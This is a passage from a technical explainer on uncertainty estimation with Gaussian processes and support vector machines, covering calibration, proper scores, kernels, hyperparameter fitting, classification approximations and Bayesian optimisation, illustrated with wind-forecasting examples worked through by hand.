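# Gaussian processes and support vector machines for uncertainty estimation: calibration, computing cost, and the choice of methods for large neural models

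## What an uncertainty estimate must do, and what a kernel model is

Gaussian processes and support vector machines are machine learning methods that use past examples to predict an outcome from an input. Both are kernel models, which means they predict by scoring how similar a new input is to stored examples. A Gaussian process returns a number with an error bar. A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes and returns a score. Turning that score into a probability takes a further step. Uncertainty estimation means attaching error bars and probabilities to predictions and checking that they are right.

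A wind farm manager can sell electricity two hours ahead, but can deliver it only if the wind blows at 8 metres per second or more. A model predicts 10. If a failed delivery costs four times as much as a missed sale, the manager should sell only when the probability of enough wind exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains this rule. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the chance of enough wind is 98% and the manager should sell. If the standard deviation is 4, the same prediction gives a chance of only 69%, and the manager should not.

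### Noise and ignorance

An error bar can be wide because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because of a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili gives each answer 50%, the same as for the coin. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but they can't find out how the coin will land before it does.

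A wind gauge in a tunnel with a steady air speed shows both kinds of uncertainty. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the average of four readings gives the true speed to within about 1/√4 = 0.5, and the average of 400 gives it to within about 0.05. The 401st reading will still be off by about 1, because averaging doesn't make the gauge less noisy. To predict the next reading, we add the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two uncertainties, which gives 1 + 0.25 after four readings and 1 + 0.0025 after 400. The 1 is aleatoric and the rest is epistemic. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses a ruler and a table to show that repeating a measurement doesn't make each single measurement more precise.

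The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when the person deciding has a third option besides yes and no. A manager facing epistemic uncertainty can wait or pay for more data, but more data will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The manager cannot tell from a probability alone which kind it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. The probability of heads is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

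The split between noise and ignorance depends on the model's inputs. If a hill shelters the farm from westerly winds, a model without wind direction as an input will treat the resulting lulls as noise. If direction is added, much of this apparent noise turns out to be ignorance. It is also uncertain whether the model is of the right type. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this uncertainty is very hard to quantify and that most methods assume the model type is correct. That assumption matters for Gaussian processes, because the quality of their error bars depends on the kernel.

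More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. If the gauge reads 0.7 too high every time, a million further readings from it will not reveal the offset, but one comparison with a reliable gauge will. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a theorem about this sort of case. It constructs a noiseless problem in which the uncertainty stays at that of a fair coin toss however much data of the usual kind is collected, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Researchers also disagree about the definition of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a learner left with two candidate models, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models not yet ruled out. *Rethinking Aleatoric and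 Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the whole aleatoric-epistemic scheme contradictory and proposes a replacement.

These objections have merit, but they matter most when the model or the source of data can change. "The part that more data reduces" has a clear meaning when there is one model and one stream of data, as in the wind tunnel and with the standard Gaussian process.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

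An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Checking this takes many forecasts, because an 80% forecast may still have been a good one even if the day stays dry. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them lay between 40% and 49%, and rain followed in eight of those cases, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

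The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the forecasts. In the survey's example of 30 predictions in five bins, the ECE is 0.187. More than half of that comes from one bin, where seven forecasts averaged 0.77 but only two of the seven events happened. The ECE also depends on which probabilities are binned. The 30 predictions come from a three-class problem, and 0.187 is the ECE for the probability of one class. Binning the model's confidence in its most likely class instead gives 0.212.

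For a quantity such as wind speed, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts for a wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. The simplest method used the latest wind speed as its forecast and based the spread on its 19 most recent errors. Its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the outcomes, and those of the most elaborate method contained 88.4%.

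Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts. A 90% interval 3 metres per second wide is sharper than one 5 metres per second wide. It can be computed without outcomes, but sharpness isn't useful on its own because anyone can state narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues propose aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Calibration alone is not very useful either. Suppose it rains on 21 days out of 70 and a forecaster announces a 30% chance every morning. Rain follows on 30% of those mornings, so the ECE is zero. But the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and someone who acts only when the probability reaches 0.8 would never act on it. Prediction intervals can have the same problem. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each of 10,000 outcomes came from a normal distribution whose mean changed from round to round. An ideal forecaster knew the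 mean, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the overall distribution of outcomes every time. The 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, so coverage hardly distinguishes them, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

### Scores that reward both

A proper score fixes this. It is a penalty that is lowest, on average, for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 followed by rain costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Over the 70 days, the forecaster who always announces 30% averages 0.21. Now let a colleague who looks at the sky announce 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of them wet, and 10% on the other 50, five of them wet. The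 colleague's ECE is zero as well, but the average Brier score is 0.11. (Conventions differ. Silva Filho and colleagues sum over both classes, rain and no rain, which doubles these figures, and Valdenegro-Toro divides that sum by the number of classes, which brings them back.)

Negative log likelihood, also known as log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. Rain after a forecast of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and rain after a forecast of 0.2 gives 1.61. For a continuous quantity, the forecast's density at the outcome replaces the probability. If the wind in the earlier example is forecast at 10 metres per second and turns out to be 11, the penalty is 1.42 with a standard deviation of 1 and 11.8 with an overconfident standard deviation of 0.2. Formulas for this measure also differ between authors. Valdenegro-Toro leaves out a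 constant and a factor of one half, which changes the 1.42 to 1.00, so raw values from different papers may not be comparable.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises a single large error less heavily. It equals the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. In the example above, it is 0.60 for the honest error bar and 0.89 for the overconfident one. It has the same units as the forecast, here metres per second, and for a prediction with no spread it equals the size of the error. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78, a difference that coverage did not show.

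The last measure, AUROC, is much less demanding because it tests only how uncertainties rank predictions. That is enough when the goal is to pick out the most dubious predictions for a person to check. AUROC is the probability that a random bad case has a higher uncertainty score than a random good one. A bad case may be a wrong prediction or an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. Suppose two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong prediction is more uncertain in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Dividing all five uncertainties by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, so it cannot replace a measure of calibration.

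### Kernels, and two ways to use them

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. The best-known one is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the signal variance, which sets the highest possible score, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Let the inputs be times of day, with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1 hour. Two moments half an hour apart score 0.88, those one hour apart score 0.61, and those three hours apart score 0.01. With ℓ = 3 hours, the last pair would score 0.61. The choice of ℓ is therefore an assumption about how long the wind at one moment remains a guide to the wind later on. Settings like s² and ℓ are called hyperparameters, and one normally fits them to data.

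Score every training example against every other, and the result is the kernel matrix K. For readings at noon, one o'clock and three o'clock it is:

| | 12:00 | 13:00 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 13:00 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 15:00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 |

In a Gaussian process this matrix is a table of covariances. The 0.61 means that the wind speeds at noon and one o'clock tend to be high or low together, and the 0.01 means that those at noon and three o'clock are almost unrelated. The standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines the process as one in which the wind speeds at any finite set of times together follow a Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several quantities. Broderick (2026) teaches from the same definition. In practice one starts with a probability distribution over curves,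 with covariances given by the table, and conditions it on the readings. At a new time of day, the centre of the resulting distribution is the prediction and its width is the error bar. The error bar is narrow close to the readings, and at a time whose covariance with every reading is near zero, it is about as wide as it was before any data came in.

A support vector machine uses the same matrix to separate two classes, such as hours with enough wind and hours without. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin, an empty strip on either side, and adds a penalty for each example that ends up inside the strip or on the wrong side. Most examples don't affect the boundary; those that do are called support vectors. For a new input, the machine adds up the kernel scores against the support vectors, each multiplied by a weight from training, and then adds a constant. The sign of this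 sum, the margin score, gives the class, and its size reflects distance from the boundary. Training doesn't push the score towards being a probability, so people fit a separate curve to convert it, usually by Platt scaling. Far from all the training data, the kernel scores shrink towards zero and leave only the constant, so an input unlike any in the data can get much the same score as an ordinary one.

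### From ore deposits to neural networks

Gaussian process prediction developed in geostatistics as kriging, named after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige, and the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* traces it to Georges Matheron's work of 1963. Machine learning researchers took up Gaussian processes in the 1990s, and Rasmussen and Williams gathered the results in their 2006 book. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed kernel support vector machines at Bell Laboratories in the first half of the 1990s, and John Platt published a method for converting their outputs into probabilities in 1999.

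In the 2010s, neural networks overtook Gaussian processes and support vector machines on images, speech and text. Neural networks learn their own representation of the input, while a kernel model relies on a measure of similarity that its designer chose. They can also handle far more data. Research on uncertainty shifted to neural networks too. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" became popular in machine learning only after work on deep networks by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and colleagues in 2016 and 2017.

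### What happens when the data doubles

Much of the reason why kernel models lost ground is cost. Write n for the number of training examples. Computer scientists describe a cost as O(n) if it doubles when n doubles, O(n²) if it goes up fourfold, and O(n³) if it goes up eightfold. The notation ignores constant factors, so it tells you how a cost grows and leaves open where it starts. Here are three imaginary jobs that each take one minute on 10,000 examples:

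| Training examples | O(n) | O(n²) | O(n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20,000 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 40,000 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 80,000 | 8 minutes | 64 minutes | 8.5 hours |

The kernel matrix has n² entries, so its memory grows as shown in the middle column. At 8 bytes per entry, it takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 examples and 51 gigabytes for 80,000. The textbook Gaussian process computation takes O(n³) time, which grows as shown in the last column. The time for one pass through the data to train a neural network grows as shown in the O(n) column.

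Anyone who wants error bars from these methods therefore needs to know whether the stated uncertainties are right, how much time and memory they take to compute, and what to use when the predictor is a large neural network whose training set is far too big for any kernel matrix.

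## Producing a prediction with an error bar from a Gaussian process

To get a prediction with an error bar, the user first chooses a mean function, a kernel, and a noise model, then fits the hyperparameters. The last step is to compute the posterior, which is the distribution over curves that remains after conditioning on the data. This step is exact algebra and can be done by hand for two data points.

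### Choosing the mean, the kernel and the noise

The mean function m(x) is the prediction without any data. Most users set it to zero or to a constant. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) also lists a linear trend as an option. Suppose the usual wind speed at the farm is 9 metres per second, so that m(x) = 9 at every time of day.

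The kernel describes how the wind speed varies around that mean. We use the squared-exponential kernel from the previous section, again with a signal variance of 1 and a length scale of 1 hour, so the wind speed typically differs from 9 metres per second by about 1 metre per second.

The usual noise model treats each reading as the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with variance σ². A gauge with a typical error of 0.1 metres per second has σ² = 0.01. This variance is added only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, because the errors in different readings are independent. If some readings come from a less accurate gauge, each reading can have its own variance on the diagonal, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) mentions.

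With σ² = 0, the posterior mean passes exactly through every data point. Even when the data are noise-free, it helps to use a small positive σ², and *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) suggests a value such as 10⁻⁴ for numerical stability. Two almost identical inputs give the kernel matrix two almost identical rows, and inverting such a matrix magnifies rounding errors.

### The two formulas

Let x be a new input, and let c be the list of kernel scores between x and each training input. The posterior at x is a Gaussian with

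mean(x) = m(x) + cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The vector y − m lists the difference between each reading and its prior mean, and K + σ²I is the kernel matrix with the noise variance added to its diagonal. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for overlap between readings. Two readings taken a minute apart carry almost the same information, and without the inverse they would count twice. The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences in y − m. In the second formula, k(x, x) is the variance before any data, and the term after the minus sign is how much the data reduce it.

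Now let the gauge read 10 at noon and 9.5 at one o'clock. Subtracting the mean of 9 and counting hours from noon gives y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 0.5 at x = 1. The kernel score between the two times is exp(−½) = 0.6065, so the matrix is

```
K + σ²I =  [ 1.01     0.6065 ]
           [ 0.6065   1.01   ]
```

To invert a 2-by-2 matrix, swap the diagonal entries, change the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, here 1.01² − 0.6065² = 0.652:

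```
(K + σ²I)⁻¹ =  [  1.549   −0.930 ]
               [ −0.930    1.549 ]
```

Multiplying the inverse by the data gives one weight for each training point: 1.549 × 1 − 0.930 × 0.5 = 1.084 for noon, and −0.930 × 1 + 1.549 × 0.5 = −0.156 for one o'clock.

At half past twelve (x = 0.5), both kernel scores are exp(−⅛) = 0.8825. The mean is 0.8825 × (1.084 − 0.156) = 0.82. The four entries of the inverse sum to 1.238, so the variance is 1 − 0.8825² × 1.238 = 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The forecast is 9.82 ± 0.19 metres per second.

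At three o'clock (x = 3) the scores are 0.011 with noon and 0.135 with one o'clock. The mean is 0.011 × 1.084 − 0.135 × 0.156 = −0.01. The data remove only 0.026 of the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.99. The forecast is 8.99 ± 0.99.

The predicted value of 0.82 is above 0.75, the average of the two readings, because the kernel favours smooth curves that drift back to the mean on both sides of the data. Such curves tend to rise a little between two high readings.

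Both standard deviations refer to the wind itself. To predict what the gauge will show, we add the noise variance, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) does for its prediction intervals. At half past twelve that gives 0.036 + 0.01 = 0.046, a standard deviation of 0.22. Some software includes the noise in the variance it returns and some doesn't. The variance reported in *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) leaves the noise out, so it covers only epistemic uncertainty. Intervals built from that variance will contain too few of the noisy readings, even if the model is perfect.

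The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, as in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). For the wind at three o'clock, this interval runs from 7.0 to 11.0.

A Gaussian process also gives the covariance between its errors at different new inputs. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, identifies this as the feature that distinguishes it from most other regression methods. In the example, the errors at 12:24 and 12:36 have a correlation of 0.98, so the average of the two forecasts is hardly more certain than either one alone. This matters to anyone who sells energy by the hour.

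### Two lessons from the example

Far from the data, the uncertainty returns to its prior level. At three o'clock the standard deviation is already 0.99, against 1 before any readings, and by evening it will be 1 to many decimal places. This is desirable for out-of-distribution inputs, but the user chose or fitted both that level and the mean that the prediction returns to. The manager from the previous section sells when the chance of at least 8 metres per second exceeds 0.8, and at three o'clock that chance is 84%, so the manager sells. If the manager had entered 8.5 as the usual wind speed, the same two readings would give 71%, and the manager would not sell.

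Second, the variance formula doesn't contain y. With the hyperparameters fixed, the error bar depends on where the readings lie and not on their values, as *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025) notes. Suppose the one o'clock reading had been 4 metres per second instead of 9.5. A fall of 6 within an hour is very unlikely under a kernel whose typical departure is 1. The forecast for half past twelve would drop to 6.8, but its standard deviation would still be 0.19. The unlikely reading could widen the error bar only if the hyperparameters were refitted.

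### Fitting the hyperparameters

The standard way to fit the hyperparameters is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over all curves. For Gaussian noise its logarithm has an exact formula:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures fit and is very negative when the readings depart from the mean in a way that the kernel makes implausible. The second term penalizes complexity. Its determinant is large when the model could have produced many different datasets, as with a very short length scale. Such a model spreads its probability over all of those datasets, so it assigns less to the data that did occur. The third term is a constant, −1.84 for two data points.

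Here are the terms for the two wind readings at several settings, with the signal variance fixed at 1. The last column gives the forecast for three o'clock, relative to 9 metres per second.

| Length scale (hours) | Noise variance | Fit | Complexity | Total with constant | Forecast at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.62 | −0.01 | −2.47 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.50 | +0.21 | −2.13 | −0.01 ± 0.99 |
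| 2 | 0.01 | −0.79 | +0.71 | −1.91 | −0.18 ± 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −4.45 | +1.75 | −4.54 | 0.32 ± 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.86 | +0.76 | −1.94 | 0.64 ± 0.32 |

With a noise variance of 0.01, the best length scale is about 2 hours. Shorter length scales treat the readings as unrelated, so their closeness does not improve the model's fit. With a length scale of 10 hours, the wind should barely change between noon and one o'clock, so an accurate gauge should not show a drop of 0.5. If the noise variance is raised to 0.1, gauge error can explain the drop.

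The third and fifth rows are thus two explanations of the same data, a changing wind with a good gauge and a steady wind with a poor one. The data are only 3% more probable under the first, but the forecasts differ a lot, at −0.18 ± 0.68 and 0.64 ± 0.32 respectively. An optimiser would settle on one setting, and its error bar would not account for the possibility of any other.

The alternative to optimising the hyperparameters is to put a prior on them and average the predictions over all settings, weighted by how well each setting explains the data. Yu and colleagues recommend this when data are scarce. Averaging the third and fifth rows with equal weights gives 0.23 ± 0.67, twice the spread of the narrower of the two. The full average has no closed-form solution and requires sampling or another approximation, so most people optimise.

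Optimising the hyperparameters can also fail. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,170 simulations on engineering test problems with 4 to 80 inputs and only 5 or 20 training examples per input. The paper gives three reasons for failure. The theory behind maximum likelihood concerns large datasets, the likelihood surface has many local peaks and flat regions, and maximising the likelihood for one kernel doesn't show whether another kernel would be better. On one problem, a model of flow through a borehole, the widely used GPyTorch package with its default settings often produced a fit no better than predicting the average every time.

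The remedies, which are easy to adopt, are to write the hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale, start the optimiser from 16 different points and keep the best result. In the regression tests with this setup, the kernel with the highest optimised likelihood was also the best, or close to it, on test data. An alternative criterion, which scores each training point by how well the others predict it, did best in a few cases with more data. With little data, it usually gave the worst uncertainty estimates, with intervals that were too narrow.

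Each evaluation of the likelihood needs the inverse and the determinant of an n-by-n matrix, and this is where the O(n³) cost comes from.

### What each kernel commits you to

Samples from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, so they have no kinks at all. The Matérn family of kernels has an extra setting ν that controls smoothness. With d for the distance between two inputs, the common versions are

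ν = 1/2: s² exp(−d/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: s² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

The first gives continuous but jagged curves, the second curves with a slope everywhere, and the third curves whose slope also changes smoothly. As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential. Here is the forecast for half past twelve from the same two readings, with ℓ = 1, s² = 1 and σ² = 0.01 throughout:

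| Kernel | Mean at x = 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The first three means are nearly the same, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of more than two because a jagged curve can vary much more than a very smooth one between two points an hour apart. The squared-exponential kernel makes the best use of limited data when the true function is smooth, as the output of many physical simulations is. When it isn't, the error bars are too narrow, which tests on held-out data reveal. Matérn kernels with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 are a safer default for measured quantities. HEBO, one of the optimisation packages that Yu and colleagues describe, uses a Matérn kernel for numerical inputs.

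All the kernels above are stationary, meaning that the score depends only on the separation between two inputs, not on their positions. A windy coast may have gusty afternoons and steady nights, and no single length scale suits both. A non-stationary kernel lets the length scale or the signal variance change with the input. With ℓ = 3 hours at night and ℓ = 0.5 hours in the afternoon, two moments an hour apart score 0.95 at night and 0.14 in the afternoon, so the error bars between readings are wider in the afternoon than at night. A simple way to vary the signal variance is to multiply a stationary kernel by g(x)g(x′), where g can be any function.

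Noack, Risser and colleagues (2026), in *gp2Scale*, argue for kernels of this kind. Theirs can also link two particular distant inputs that behave alike without linking every other pair with the same separation, which a stationary kernel can't do. But such kernels have many hyperparameters, and the likelihood has so many local peaks that a purely local optimiser is ineffective, so they sample the hyperparameters instead. The extra freedom therefore needs a good deal of data, or firm knowledge of where the behaviour changes. In Johnson and colleagues' one-dimensional examples, with 20 noise-free points each, a smooth stationary kernel, which lacks this freedom, followed sharp local features where it had data but failed at jumps.

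The sum or product of two valid kernels is also a valid kernel, so a user can multiply a periodic kernel with a 24-hour period by a squared-exponential kernel to describe a daily pattern that slowly changes shape. With several inputs, such as time, temperature and pressure, users commonly give each input its own length scale. An input whose length scale turns out to be very long hardly affects the prediction. Users can also learn the kernel with a neural network.

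### When the outcome is a class

Suppose the data record only whether each hour had enough wind. A Gaussian process can't model yes-or-no outcomes directly, so the classifier uses the process to model a hidden function f and converts its value into a probability with the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−f)). When f is 0, the probability is 50%, and when f is 2, it is 88%.

With Gaussian noise, the prior and the likelihood of each reading are both Gaussian in f, so the posterior is too, but a yes-or-no label has a logistic likelihood, which makes the posterior non-Gaussian. For example, if a single hour is labelled "enough wind" and the prior on f at that hour has mean 0 and variance 25, the label makes negative values of f unlikely. It barely distinguishes f = 5 from f = 10, since both make "enough wind" almost certain. The posterior therefore has a steep left side and a long right tail, with its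 peak at 2.3 and its mean at 3.8.

*Gaussian Process Classification for Variable Fidelity Data* (2018) describes prediction in two stages. The first averages over the hidden values at the training points to get the distribution of f at the new input, and the second averages the logistic curve over that distribution. With n labels, the first stage is an n-dimensional integral with no closed-form solution. Three approximations are standard, and all of them replace the posterior with a Gaussian.

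Laplace's method finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. The fit does not depend on the posterior's shape away from the peak.

Expectation propagation replaces the contribution of each label with a Gaussian factor. For one label at a time, it restores the exact logistic factor, computes the mean and variance of the resulting distribution, and adjusts the Gaussian factor so that the approximation has the same mean and variance. It cycles through the labels until the factors stop changing.

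Variational inference searches a family of Gaussians for the one closest to the true posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log ratio of the approximate to the true posterior density, averaged under the approximation. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so the same optimisation can also fit the hyperparameters.

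For the single labelled hour, one can compute the exact answer numerically and compare:

| Method | Mean of f | Standard deviation of f | Probability of enough wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.8 | 3.3 | 85% |
| Laplace | 2.3 | 2.8 | 75% |
| Expectation propagation | 3.8 | 3.3 | 84% |
| Variational inference | 3.7 | 3.1 | 85% |

Laplace's method loses ten percentage points because it centres its Gaussian on the peak of the posterior. A single label is an easy case for the other two methods, which differ more from each other when many labels interact.

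Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found expectation propagation superior to Laplace's method, and surprisingly accurate when they compared it with a careful sampling scheme. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared many algorithms on two-class problems and recommended expectation propagation in almost all cases, except when computing time is very limited.

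Many people still use variational inference because the update rules of expectation propagation are awkward to program in modern neural network software. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) uses variational inference for its simplicity, while acknowledging that other methods sometimes give better results.

Another shortcut avoids approximating the posterior by turning each label into made-up numerical readings, high for the observed class and low for every other class. Each reading gets its own noise variance, and the exact regression formulas then apply. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) compares several ways of making up the readings. A version based on Laplace's method tended to have higher error and worse calibration, particularly with many classes.

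Johnson and colleagues use this shortcut to compare kernels on four classification datasets. A lower training loss (a higher marginal likelihood) did not reliably mean a better classifier. On a seven-class dataset of steel plate faults, the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 had the worst training loss but the lowest expected calibration error and, by a small margin, the highest accuracy of the Gaussian processes. They also ran TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables that can predict on a new table without further training. It was slightly ahead of the Gaussian processes on average, but they overtook it in accuracy from 200 training examples on in the one dataset with two classes and purely numerical inputs.

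### Using the error bar to choose the next experiment

Error bars can guide decisions as well as warn of unreliable predictions. The main example is Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something that is slow or expensive to test. It fits a Gaussian process to the tests so far, scores each candidate setting by its predicted mean and standard deviation, tests the highest-scoring one, adds the result to the data and repeats. The scoring rule is called the acquisition function. Laboratories use the method to search for materials and molecules, and engineers use it to tune robots and other controlled machines. Most of this tuning work relies on Gaussian processes, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

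We can reuse the numbers from the wind example, where x is now the angle of a turbine's blades, in degrees from the factory setting, and y is the gain in power, in per cent. The engineer has tested x = 0, with a gain of 1, and x = 1, with a gain of 0.5. The candidates for the next test are x = 0.5, with a predicted gain of 0.82 ± 0.19, and x = 3, with a predicted gain of −0.01 ± 0.99.

The simplest rule is to test the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the mean plus β standard deviations. With β = 2, x = 0.5 scores 0.82 + 2 × 0.19 = 1.20 and x = 3 scores −0.01 + 2 × 0.99 = 1.97, so the engineer tests x = 3. Its expected gain is lower, but it scores higher because its prediction is much more uncertain. With β = 0, the score is just the mean, so the engineer would test x = 0.5. The choice changes to x = 3 once β exceeds about 1.04.

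Two other common rules compare each candidate with the best result so far, here 1. The probability of improvement is the chance of beating it. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the candidate beats it, counting a failure as zero:

expected improvement = (mean − best) Φ(z) + sd × φ(z), with z = (mean − best)/sd

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is its density at z.

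| Rule | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Probability of improvement | 17% | 15% |
| Expected improvement | 0.018 | 0.079 |

The probability of improvement is slightly higher at x = 0.5. But a gain there would be tiny, because the standard deviation is only 0.19, while a gain at x = 3 could be large. Expected improvement accounts for the size of the gain and is more than four times as high at x = 3. Yu and colleagues warn that choosing points by probability of improvement tends to keep the search close to known good settings unless the user requires a minimum gain. Here, requiring a gain of at least 0.1 is enough to reverse the choice, since the probability is then 7% at x = 0.5 and 13% at x = 3.

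As long as the hyperparameters are fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the test results, so the engineer can calculate before running the test that it will cut the standard deviation at x = 3 from 0.99 to 0.10.

If the error bars are too narrow, the search keeps testing near the best known setting and may never find a better one elsewhere, and if they are too wide, it wastes tests on unpromising regions. Johnson and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with TabPFN in the same search loop, using expected improvement and starting with five tests per input dimension, followed by up to 30 more. The Gaussian process did better on every problem except one, where the outputs covered such a large range that the standard rescaling failed. Part of its lead may come from the search rather than the error bars, because the Gaussian process could use gradients to find the highest-scoring candidate,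 while TabPFN had to pick from a list of 5,000.

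## Turning a support vector machine's score into a probability

A support vector machine's score has no built-in link to a probability, unlike the hidden function of a Gaussian process classifier. A separate curve can convert the score into a probability, but how well this works depends on what information training puts into the score.

### The training problem

Label each training hour y = +1 if it had enough wind and y = −1 if it did not. The score is f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features of the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the bias. The features satisfy φ(x)·φ(x′) = k(x, x′), so the kernel score of two inputs is the product of their feature lists. Training chooses w and b to minimise

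½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The edges of the margin lie where f = +1 and f = −1. The strip between them has width 2/‖w‖, so minimising the first term widens the margin. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which penalises examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. For an hour with enough wind, a score of 1.3 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.4 gives 0.6, and a score of −0.5 gives 1.5. C sets how heavily these violations count. Textbooks call this the soft-margin problem because it allows violations.

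The feature list can be infinitely long, so many programs solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which needs only kernel scores. It has one multiplier aᵢ per training example. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives w = Σ aᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ) and Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0. Substituting these back leaves

maximise Σ aᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼyᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C and Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0

and the score becomes a weighted sum of kernels plus the bias:

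f(x) = Σ aᵢyᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Examples beyond the margin on the correct side have aᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. The others are the support vectors. Those with aᵢ strictly between 0 and C lie on the edge of the margin, where yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1, and this equation gives b.

A small example can be solved by hand. It has ten training hours from ten different days, nine with enough wind and one without, and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 hour, so the kernel score between any two of them is practically zero. With C = 2, each windy hour gets a multiplier of 0.2, the calm hour gets 1.8, and the bias b is 0.8. The windy hours then score 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the calm one scores −1.8 + 0.8 = −1. The bias is positive because windy hours outnumber calm ones.

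### Why the hinge loss does not estimate a probability

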